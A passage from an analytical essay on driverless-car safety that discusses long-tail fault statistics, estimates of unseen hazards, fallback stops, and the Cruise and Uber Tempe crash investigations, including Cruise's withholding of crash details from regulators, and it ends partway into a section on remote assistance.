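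Koopman uses a similar example to show what a long test programme achieves. He assumes a car that fails about once per million miles and a billion miles of testing, which he puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If the car has 100 kinds of fault, each appears about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. If it has 100,000 kinds, nearly all of the thousand or so failures are different, and testing reveals only about 1 per cent of the faults. Fixing all of those reduces the failure rate only to once per 1.01 million miles.

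The general rule, if all kinds are equally common and every repair works, is

remaining failure rate = f × e^(−f × T / N)

where f is the original failure rate per mile, T is the distance driven in testing and N is the number of kinds of fault. The distance needed to halve the failure rate is about 0.69 × N / f. That is 7 million miles for the ten-fault car and 69 billion for the long-tail car. Waymo's whole fleet, at its current pace, would take almost 350 years to drive that far.

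Real cars probably have some common faults and a great many rare ones. Suppose a car fails once every million miles, with half of its failures coming from 10 kinds of fault and the other half from 100,000. A billion miles of testing would remove almost all of the common half, reducing the rate to one failure every two million miles. After that, the car would barely improve. Koopman calls this a testing ceiling, and engineers could not predict where it lies from the early progress alone.

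All of this assumes that repairs succeed. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained model handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. Such a model can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but finding the data to correct a fault may be laborious. If two of the ten repairs to the ten-fault car fail, the car will keep failing once every 5 million miles, however long the test lasts.

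The evidence that driving has such a long tail is only suggestive. Koopman puts a question mark after the distribution's name on the slide that shows it. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues report that a simple formula, the shifted power law, describes the variability of both human and automated driving, including its extremes. Under a power law, extreme behaviour is much more common than under a bell curve. They also found that simulators calibrated on real traffic often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent the extremes poorly, which is a reason to distrust simulated mileage. The power law does not show how many kinds of fault a particular car has, because a single kind of manoeuvre, such as hard braking, can itself have a long tail.

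### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can get some idea of N from its own records. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. Ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. Applied to a log of surprises, the Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all surprises logged

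Suppose a fleet has logged 200 surprises over 200 million miles, and 60 of them were each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 60/200, or 30 per cent. Since the fleet averages one surprise per million miles, it should expect a new kind about every 3.3 million miles.

This works because we can treat a surprise picked at random from the log as if it had come last. It would then have been new only if no other entry was of the same kind, which is true of 60 of the 200 entries.

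The estimate differs sharply between Koopman's two cars. After a billion miles, the car with 100 kinds of fault has met almost every kind several times, so the chance that its next failure will be of a new kind is close to zero. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 failures in the log are of kinds seen only once, so the chance is about 99 per cent. Both cars failed equally often during the test, but their makers should expect very different results from more testing.

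The estimate can go wrong in several ways. If engineers repair each fault after it first appears, it may never recur, and every kind will look like a one-off. They should therefore count the situations the car met, or replay them all on one version of the software. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort the situations. If "pedestrian" is a single kind, almost nothing is new, but if every pedestrian with a different object counts separately, almost everything is. Surprises that nobody notices are missing from the log. The estimate also covers only how often new kinds will appear, not how much harm they will do.

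A log of this sort would still be more informative than a company's assurance that an incident was an edge case. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that in the case California complained about, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that a spokesman for the state's DMV said there had been similar incidents on 18 May. The log would record these as repeated failures, which testing can fix.

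### Brooks's list, nine years later

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described situations from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that he expected to trouble driverless cars for many years. Most were ordinary, and he thought they were very likely to arise.

One morning Brooks drove to the end of his one-way street and found that roadworks had closed the only legal way out, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. An empty car that always obeyed the law would be stuck there, and more empty cars would pile up behind it. A police officer might then have to clear them by gesturing which should go first and which second, and Brooks was fairly sure no neural network of the time could follow such gestures.

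Brooks also asked when a car should sound its horn. A gentle toot will prompt a driver who is texting to move, but it is cruel if someone is helping a frail person out of the vehicle ahead. It makes sense for a car behind a rubbish truck to turn off at the next side street, because the truck will stop again every few yards, but a delivery truck probably won't. He also wondered how a tow-truck operator could be sure that an empty car would not drive away, how a driver who hit an empty car would exchange insurance details, and who would refuel such a car.

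| Brooks's case | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taxis driving with nobody inside | Routine for Waymo |
| Roadworks missing from the map | Not reliable: repeated entries into freeway construction zones |
| Police directing traffic | Not reliable: a car tried to pass patrol cars holding back traffic, and Waymo issued a recall that covered hand-directed junctions |
| Refuelling, towing, exchanging details after a crash | A fleet owner can use staff and set procedures |
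| Judging why the vehicle ahead has stopped, and whether to sound the horn | Crash figures reveal little either way |

Companies have managed the cases that mainly required organisation, and enough of the driving to run a commercial service. Two of the cases that require a car to understand what other people are doing, roadworks and police officers, still cause trouble. Neither is rare, which counts against the idea that only exotic events remain unsolved.

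Brooks's forecast of the timing has held up well. He expected all these problems to be solved eventually, but thought even partial adoption would take at least a decade. Driverless taxis reached the public in one city by 2020, and they still account for a tiny share of American driving. Disengagements, the occasions when a test car's human driver takes over, fell sharply between 2015 and 2016, and another reader asked him whether this meant that progress had become exponential. But a car with a few common faults and a long tail of rare ones would also improve quickly at first.

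### Deploy anyway, or keep a person

A reader signing as Brad replied to Brooks that the list did not have to be complete. Companies would put every odd event into a simulator, generate a thousand variants of it and test each new version of the software against all of them. The number of situations that caused trouble would shrink but never reach zero. "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them," he wrote. In the remaining situations, cars could avoid difficult streets or call a control centre.

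Koopman concludes from the same endless list that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote human help, except in tightly limited conditions. He thinks that catching enough edge cases to operate without that help is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Steve Shwartz, a veteran AI researcher, argued in The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2021) that developers should prove a system is at least as safe as a human driver in its intended conditions before putting it on public roads. He was less concerned about a slow shuttle on a single street, where few unexpected things can happen and those that do are unlikely to hurt anyone.

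The ten-fault car and the long-tail car fail equally often today, so the length of the list does not show which of these views is right. If human drivers have comparable failures every 200,000 miles, both cars are five times safer, and keeping the long-tail car off the road because its faults are endless would cause more harm than deploying it. If human drivers have such failures only every 2 million miles, both cars are twice as dangerous. Engineers could then make the ten-fault car safe through supervised testing, but the long-tail car would stay dangerous for decades.

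A long tail of rare faults mainly weakens the case for releasing a system that is barely safer than people, or slightly less safe, and relying on experience to improve it. It matters little for a system that is already much safer. In RAND's early scenario, cars go from 10 per cent safer to about 90 per cent safer in 15 years. That improvement is plausible if most crashes come from a modest number of faults that a large fleet will soon expose, but not if they come from a hundred thousand different faults.

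A fleet that moves to a new city encounters a different mix of rare situations, so its net risk has to be partly reassessed with each expansion. This is a stronger argument for staged release than for waiting.

Koopman's position also has a weakness, since it depends on cars detecting when they need help, which he admits is far from solved. If the problem stays unsolved, the people assigned to rescue a car could also fail in the situations it cannot handle.

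### Cars that reason about new situations

Some developers now think that collecting cases is the wrong approach. Ed Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that there are so many rare situations that a car keeps meeting ones its developers have not collected. A 16-year-old who has just finished driver's education has seen very little, but can work out what to do because she understands how people behave. Olson estimated that learning by memorisation takes hundreds of millions of miles of data, while a system that could reason would need far less.

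Collecting driving data is also inefficient. Laura Major, chief executive of Motional, said less than 1 per cent of the data from its fleet is useful, and the company built software to search for the useful part. Others generate artificial scenes, such as broken traffic lights or dangerous weather, to fill gaps in the data. Koopman expects generative AI to help with this, particularly with unusual combinations of ordinary things, but doubts it will be enough.

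Large pretrained models may help by bringing outside knowledge to driving. A model that has learned from huge collections of images and text may have encountered disco balls, parades and flooded streets before it is trained to drive. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that end-to-end models give a vehicle more reasoning ability, and pointed to Alpamayo, a set of driving models, simulation tools and data that Nvidia announced in January 2026. Shwartz objected in 2021 that nobody knew how to build common sense into computers, but that objection is weaker now that language models can answer everyday questions about most situations. A car must still reach its answer in time, from imperfect sensor data, and almost never get it badly wrong.

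These are opinions from people in or close to the industry, and none came with test results. A convincing test would exclude whole types of situations from a model's training, then compare how the model, an older system and human drivers handle them. It would also have to check the pretraining data, because a situation missing from the driving data may still have appeared there.

Waymo's results by city offer some indirect evidence of how its cars handle unfamiliar conditions. In Atlanta, where it has driven only 8.6 million miles, its cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, against 6.44 for human drivers. In Austin the figures are 0.52 and 3.25. These are reductions of 87 and 84 per cent, slightly better than the 82 per cent for all five areas together. The cars have evidently kept most of their skill in places where they have relatively little experience. But Waymo prepares for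 each city before opening there, and injury rates depend mostly on ordinary events such as turns and lane changes. These results therefore show that the cars cope with new streets, but are much weaker evidence of how they cope with new kinds of situation.

The failures around school buses and roadworks suggest the opposite. A system that understood why traffic stops for children should not need separate training on each arrangement of bus, sign and street. These failures are weak evidence against pretrained models in general, since companies build their systems differently, but they show that a capable commercial system can drive hundreds of millions of miles without reliably acquiring that understanding.

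Theory also gives reason for caution. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, argues in *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* that adding data brings slower improvement when many situations have more than one correct response and the hard situations are spread along a heavy tail. Driving meets both conditions. Mobileye derived the result for a simplified model and only conjectures that deep networks would do worse. It also sells an alternative to learning everything from data, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

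### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Engineers already have a standard, ISO 21448, for systems they cannot prove perfect. It covers dangers that remain when every component of a car works as designed, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a working camera and bug-free software may misclassify a cyclist as a shadow. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware faults and software bugs.

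Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios into four groups by whether each scenario is known and whether it is hazardous. Testing starts with the known hazards. Engineers identify what triggers each one, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and improve the system, restrict where it operates or arrange a safe response. They repeat the tests until the remaining risk from known hazards is acceptable.

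To find unknown hazards, developers drive long distances on varied roads, run randomised simulations and look for combinations of conditions that nobody specified. When they find a hazard, they add it to the known group and deal with it. Fewer unknown hazards remain as this continues, but developers never claim to have found them all. Before release, they have to argue, with evidence, that the risk from the remaining unknown hazards is acceptably low, and after release they have to keep watching for hazards they missed.

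Shwartz objects that neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600, a later standard written for automated vehicles, establishes how safe a system is, because developers cannot test for edge cases they do not know about. He is right that no list of passed tests can establish this, but a developer can estimate how often unknown hazards still appear by using the mileage formula for the total rate of hazards and the Good-Turing estimate for the share that are new. If a fleet encounters a new hazard every 3 million miles and the rate is not falling, the developer has a weak case for release unless those hazards are mild or the car responds safely to them.

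The weak point of ISO 21448 is that it leaves developers to set and defend their own target for the remaining risk. Two companies could follow the same process and release cars with very different levels of danger. When Shwartz wrote, American regulators did not require companies to follow either standard.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that repeatedly driving a car and fixing each failure might never make it acceptably safe if the tail of rare events is heavy enough. He concluded that the car must also detect when it meets something unexpected, so that it can stay safe without knowing what it has met.

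## Stopping as a fallback

In the simplest form of premise 3, the car carries out its own fallback by stopping. It has to detect that it has reached a limit, choose a manoeuvre, carry it out with whatever systems still work, wait, and then either drive on or be towed.

A standard from ISO (2024), the international standards body, covers the middle of this sequence, the minimal risk manoeuvres that bring a car to a minimal risk condition. It classifies these manoeuvres, sets out how a car should choose between them, and gives tests for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. It does not cover how the car detects that it needs to stop.

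### Noticing the limit

A misread scene is harder to detect than a failed sensor because the detector usually relies on the same sensors as the driving software, and often on the same learned model. Engineers can use the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, check whether several models disagree, or measure how much a scene differs from the training data. All of these methods can fail when an unusual scene closely resembles a familiar one, as in Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign.

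Even when a car's makers have written down its limits, the car can exceed them undetected. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that leaves its operational design domain this way because its onboard systems don't monitor every condition that defines the domain. The car may keep driving normally, but it becomes dangerous if something else breaks and it has to stop in conditions the stop wasn't designed for.

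A more sensitive detector misses fewer dangerous situations but raises more false alarms. Suppose that in every million miles a car meets 100 dangerous situations it cannot handle. Its detector catches 99 of them but also raises a false alarm every 100 miles. The car then misses one situation and makes 10,000 needless stops, so only about 1 per cent of its stops are necessary. At that rate, a fleet that drives roughly 550,000 miles a day, as Waymo's does, would make about 5,500 needless stops a day.

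Needless stops also carry some risk. If a car stopped needlessly once every 100 miles, and one in 10,000 of those stops led to an injury crash, the stops would add one injury crash per million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.67 per million miles from all causes.

Engineers could make the detector less sensitive. Suppose a less sensitive setting misses five of the 100 cases but raises a false alarm only every 1,000 miles. It then misses four more cases than the more sensitive setting but causes 9,000 fewer needless stops. The more sensitive setting is better only if a missed case does more than 2,250 times as much harm as a needless stop. That is plausible on a quiet street, where a needless stop costs a few seconds, but much less so on a freeway, where stopping in a lane could kill someone. The right sensitivity therefore depends on where the car would stop.

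When a car's software is uncertain, the car can slow down first instead of stopping immediately. Slowing causes little disruption and gives the sensors more time to collect data. Designers can also require an alarm to last two seconds before the car acts on it. This filters out brief glitches, but at 30 mph the car travels 88 feet in that time.

A good detector still helps a lot, because the car only has to detect trouble, not solve it. A car with 100,000 kinds of fault would need a separate repair for nearly every one, while a single detector might catch thousands of kinds that no engineer has listed. In the example, it reduces 100 dangerous situations to one. But a developer can measure the 99 per cent catch rate only on situations it has already collected, and the detector may do worse on others, especially those that look ordinary.

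### Choosing and carrying out a stop

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop. Some are failures or bad conditions within its operational design domain, such as a lost power supply, flash ice or a radio dead spot. Others arise when the car reaches the limits of that domain. The rest are situations the car's designers did not plan for, including combinations of events they thought too improbable to consider. The cause affects which manoeuvre is safe. A car that has run into fog may still be able to pull over, but one that has lost its side sensors cannot tell whether the next lane is clear.

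Braking in a straight line requires the least working equipment. Brettin and colleagues cite their earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street with another car behind it. Under their assumptions, a rear-end collision was likely even when the remotely driven car braked no harder than a person would.

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but a fault may leave the car unable to do it. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ranked its cars' condition in five "degraded states", according to an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In the mildest state, the car finishes its shift. In the next, it completes its trip under tighter limits and returns to the depot. With a more serious fault, it pulls over. If it has lost part of its main driving system, a backup slows it gradually while steering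 it away from places such as intersections. If the main system has failed completely, the car stops quickly in its lane, even if that is in an intersection.

Backup systems help only if the fault that disables the main system does not disable them too. Kröger and Brettin cite experience from nuclear power, where making failure extremely unlikely required safety systems of different designs, such as different kinds of emergency diesel generators, and not just more copies of the same one.

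### Where a stopped car is safe

The danger of stopping in a live traffic lane depends mostly on speed and visibility. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, needs about 85 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 345 feet from 65 mph. Most drivers on a straight city street can see far enough ahead to stop, but a driver coming round a freeway bend may not. City drivers are also more used to stopped vehicles ahead.

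A tunnel often has no shoulder, may block the radio link, and can fill quickly with smoke from a fire. Kröger and Brettin list a lost link as one reason to stop, so a badly designed car could stop in a tunnel because it had lost contact and then be unable to call for help. If the car can still drive, it should drive out.

Stopping on a railway crossing is nearly always worse than carrying on, because a loaded freight train can take a mile or more to stop. A car should check that there is room on the far side before it enters. If a fault appears while the car is on the tracks, it should keep moving until it is off them, even if its sensors are working poorly.

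A car that stops across a fire station exit may put nobody in the street at risk, but it harms the person waiting for the fire engine. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition refers only to the risk of a crash, so this car would still satisfy it. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) criticise this narrow focus in *When Stopping Fails*. They accept that slowing or stopping when unsure reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but argue for cars that also interact with people. A firefighter could then tell the car to move.

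Developers can mark tunnels, crossings and fire stations on a map as places where the car must not stop if it has any alternative. A map does not help with a fire hose laid across the road or an ambulance that needs to get past, because these appear without warning. Stopping is meant to spare the car from having to understand the scene, but the car still has to understand it well enough to recognize where stopping would do harm.

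### Smith's floor

The SAE definition sets no minimum standard for where a car should stop. Smith's proposal, published by Stanford CIS, would split the minimal risk condition into two. The "attainable" condition is the best the car can reach given everything that has gone wrong. The "expected" condition is the best that a working automated driving system (ADS) could reach given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. Under Smith's minimum standard for the expected condition, the car should stop outside any active travel lane unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS makes that impossible.

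If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets the expectation. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, a stop in the lane may be the best it can do and still count as a failure, because a working ADS would have got the car off the road. Smith does not think every such failure deserves blame.

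The floor also separates SAE's Level 3 from Level 4. Without it, a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can achieve, so any car that reliably stops somewhere qualifies as Level 4. Level 3 would then no longer be a separate category, because the typical Level 3 car already stops in its lane when the person inside fails to take over. With the floor, the developer of a Level 4 system promises that the system itself will get the car out of traffic, while the developer of a Level 3 system relies on a person for that.

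After Waymo's cars stopped in live lanes during the San Francisco blackout, Smith said that a car is arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not. That label would be awkward for a taxi, because its passengers are not there to take over the driving.

Smith admits that it is hard to say where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. His floor is still useful in practice because a developer could not excuse a car for stopping in traffic by saying it had no backup power. But the floor specifies only where the car should end up, and getting there may be more dangerous than staying put.

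### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman stepped against her signal into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together a timeline from the reports Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
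|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The woman enters the crosswalk while both cars accelerate towards it |
| 4.7 before | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
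| 1.78 after | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 after | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 after | The car detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 after | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, thought a reasonable human driver in the taxi's position would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman replies that, by Exponent's figures, the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports him. The taxi was travelling at 27 feet a second, and a hard stop at 0.8 g would have taken about 14 feet. That left about a quarter of a second to react, which is enough time for a computer but not for a person.

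The dragging had a different cause. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after a serious frontal impact but to pull over after a milder side impact. The collision detector relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Just before impact, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the detector placed her beside the car and reported a side impact. The pull-over rule should still have let the car stay where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The car would probably not have moved if either the impact report or the map had been correct.

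A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but never identified them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which put it into one of its degraded states. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A simple wheel check caught a problem that the cameras and lidar had missed, but four seconds too late.

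Exponent found no broken hardware or software bug behind the crash. Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event as an "insane hypothetical". The way the pedestrian ended up in front of the car was certainly rare, but the car then made a more basic mistake by driving on after hitting something it could not locate. A rule to stay put after hitting anything other than a vehicle, until a person has looked, would have prevented the dragging without the software having to interpret the crash. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

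Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving the car because critics had attacked the company for leaving cars stranded in traffic. The car moved to get out of traffic, as Smith's floor requires, so the floor needs an exception for cases where the car cannot detect whether anyone is underneath or around it.

### What Cruise withheld

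At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it. Connection problems probably stopped NHTSA and California's DMV from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to them. NHTSA received the full video within hours and the DMV ten days later. Cruise showed journalists a clip that left out the dragging.

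Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to NHTSA. The agency asserted in its consent order with Cruise that the company knew about the dragging when it filed the reports.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included GM and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise was by then also cooperating with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which weakens Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent.

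The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere within days, and on 2 November it recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car still. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which set the penalty at $112,500. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*) and agreed to pay another $500,000 in its deal with the prosecutors. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The fines were small compared with the loss of the business, and Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging did more to shut down its service than the crash itself.

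### Leaving a stop

The Cruise car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Kröger and Brettin argue that regulators have paid too little attention to how vehicles resume driving after a stop. European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause is gone. They do not cover cases where the cause remains or the car has only partly recovered.

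To explore what could happen next, Kröger and Brettin took five possible causes of a stop and held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable people. For each cause, the participants worked through a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The exercise did not estimate how likely any outcome was. The car could stop safely in most of the cases, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many branches ended with a partly faulty car driving back into traffic for a time, because that seemed less risky than staying where it was.

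Sometimes it is dangerous both to leave a faulty car where it is and to move it. If someone moved a faulty car from a motorway lane, it might reach the shoulder, or it might swerve into a faster lane and stop there. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping cars off roads where a stop would leave them in unacceptable danger, even if they can drive well there. Developers could then deal with the problem when they choose routes and have time to think. But a strict version of this rule would exclude many tunnels and bridges where ordinary cars also break down. Letting an automated car use those roads could still reduce net risk if it seldom needs to stop.

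Brettin and colleagues propose a similar limit for remote driving and remote assistance. If the connection fails while an operator is guiding a car through roadworks, the car's ADS has to stop the car in a place where the ADS was never meant to drive. They would therefore allow remote operation only if the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without a connection, perhaps using a separate system built only for that purpose.

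Under this rule, safety would no longer depend on a perfect radio link, which developers cannot guarantee because they do not control the phone masts or the other traffic on the network. But remote help could extend the car's range only to places where the stopping system works, and that system would have to handle some of the conditions that the ADS could not. Stopping at a construction site should be easier than driving through one, but Brettin and colleagues support this with a worked example, not road tests.

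### Machines that cannot simply stop

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a small drone can hover only until its battery runs low, so the fallback for either has to end in a landing.

Drone operators plan for a "lost link", the loss of the radio connection through which they control the aircraft. The drone treats the link as lost when it has received no valid signal for a set time. A typical consumer drone then climbs to a preset height, flies back to where it took off and lands. A larger drone follows a route planned in advance, and may circle at a chosen point while its operators try to reconnect. In the United States, it can transmit code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that it has lost its link, so they can keep other aircraft away.

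These procedures can fail in the same ways as a car's. In April 2006, an operator of a US border-patrol Predator B switched to a second console after the first one locked up. A lever on the second console was in the wrong position and cut off the engine's fuel. As the aircraft descended, it lost its link and began its preset procedure, which was designed for a working engine. The aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona. In August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link, and a software fault kept it from following its instructions to return. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control and landed it safely.

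Garmin makes an emergency autoland system for light aircraft, for use when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can turn it on by pressing a button, or it can switch itself on if, for example, the pilot stops responding. It picks a suitable airport, taking account of weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, and tells controllers its plan by radio. It then flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. American regulators first certified it in 2020.

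Its first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, according to Garmin. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system switched itself on because of the low pressure. It broadcast by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft's operator said that both pilots were conscious and capable but chose to let the system continue because of the difficult conditions. It landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

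The system was wrong about the pilots, but the mistake did little harm because landing was a sensible response to lost pressure whether or not they were conscious. The loss of pressure that triggered the landing was also easy to measure. Like a missing radio signal or a pressed button, it is much easier to detect than the fact that a system has misread a street.

The plane's surroundings also help. Its possible destinations are surveyed runways already listed in a database. Controlled airspace has relatively few other users, most of them miles apart, and controllers can direct them out of the way. The plane may block the runway after landing, but the airport can close that runway and send other aircraft elsewhere. A driverless car with a fault has nobody to clear the street for it and no advance notice of where pedestrians intend to go.

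Drones that deliver parcels in cities lack some of these advantages. They fly low, often where air traffic controllers do not keep them apart, and their routes home may cross. If a mobile network fails across a city, dozens could start the same return procedure at once.

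## People as a fallback

Premise 3 often relies on people. A test car may carry an operator who takes over when the automation makes a mistake. The operator has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong. A driverless taxi relies on remote helpers instead, who can act only if the car asks for help and one of them is free to answer.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system (ADS). Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between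 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
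| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again, directly ahead. Steering round her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the system to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators sometimes encountered them and had trained for them.

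Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car gave Vasquez no warning during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it was too late, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. This left the car dependent on Vasquez. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The standard emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

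The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The agency named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised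 probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the automation on. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people monitor automation poorly and do worse the less often it fails, which researchers call automation complacency. The agency had already found that overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in 2016 and 2018 in which drivers were supposed to supervise Level 2 systems.

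Complacency cancels some of the benefit of better automation. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and its alert operator catches 99 per cent of them, so one gets through every 1,000 miles. Engineers then improve the car until it makes one every 10,000 miles, but the bored operator now catches only half, so one gets through every 20,000 miles. Making the car 1,000 times better has made the car and operator together only 20 times better. That is still a large improvement, so complacency is no reason to keep the worse car. But a company can't assume that operators will catch the same share of mistakes in a later version as they did in an early prototype.

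People respond better to alarms. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If an alarm had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, the same response time would have left 2.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that the car could brake to a halt in 2.1 seconds. But the system had not yet identified her as a hazard. An alarm for every object it couldn't classify would have sounded constantly, and Vasquez might have learned to ignore it. An operator who waits for alarms therefore needs the car to detect its own trouble early, which a car that stops by itself must also do.

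When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. This system would have detected Vasquez's phone use, but it is less useful when an operator faces the road and has stopped thinking about it.

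### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance avoids much of the vigilance problem, because helpers respond to requests instead of watching a car that is driving well. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares remote assistance at seven American companies, using their answers to the senator's questions in early 2026. A car typically requests help when it can't proceed or its software has low confidence about how to. The helper may give guidance, clarify what is happening or approve a manoeuvre.

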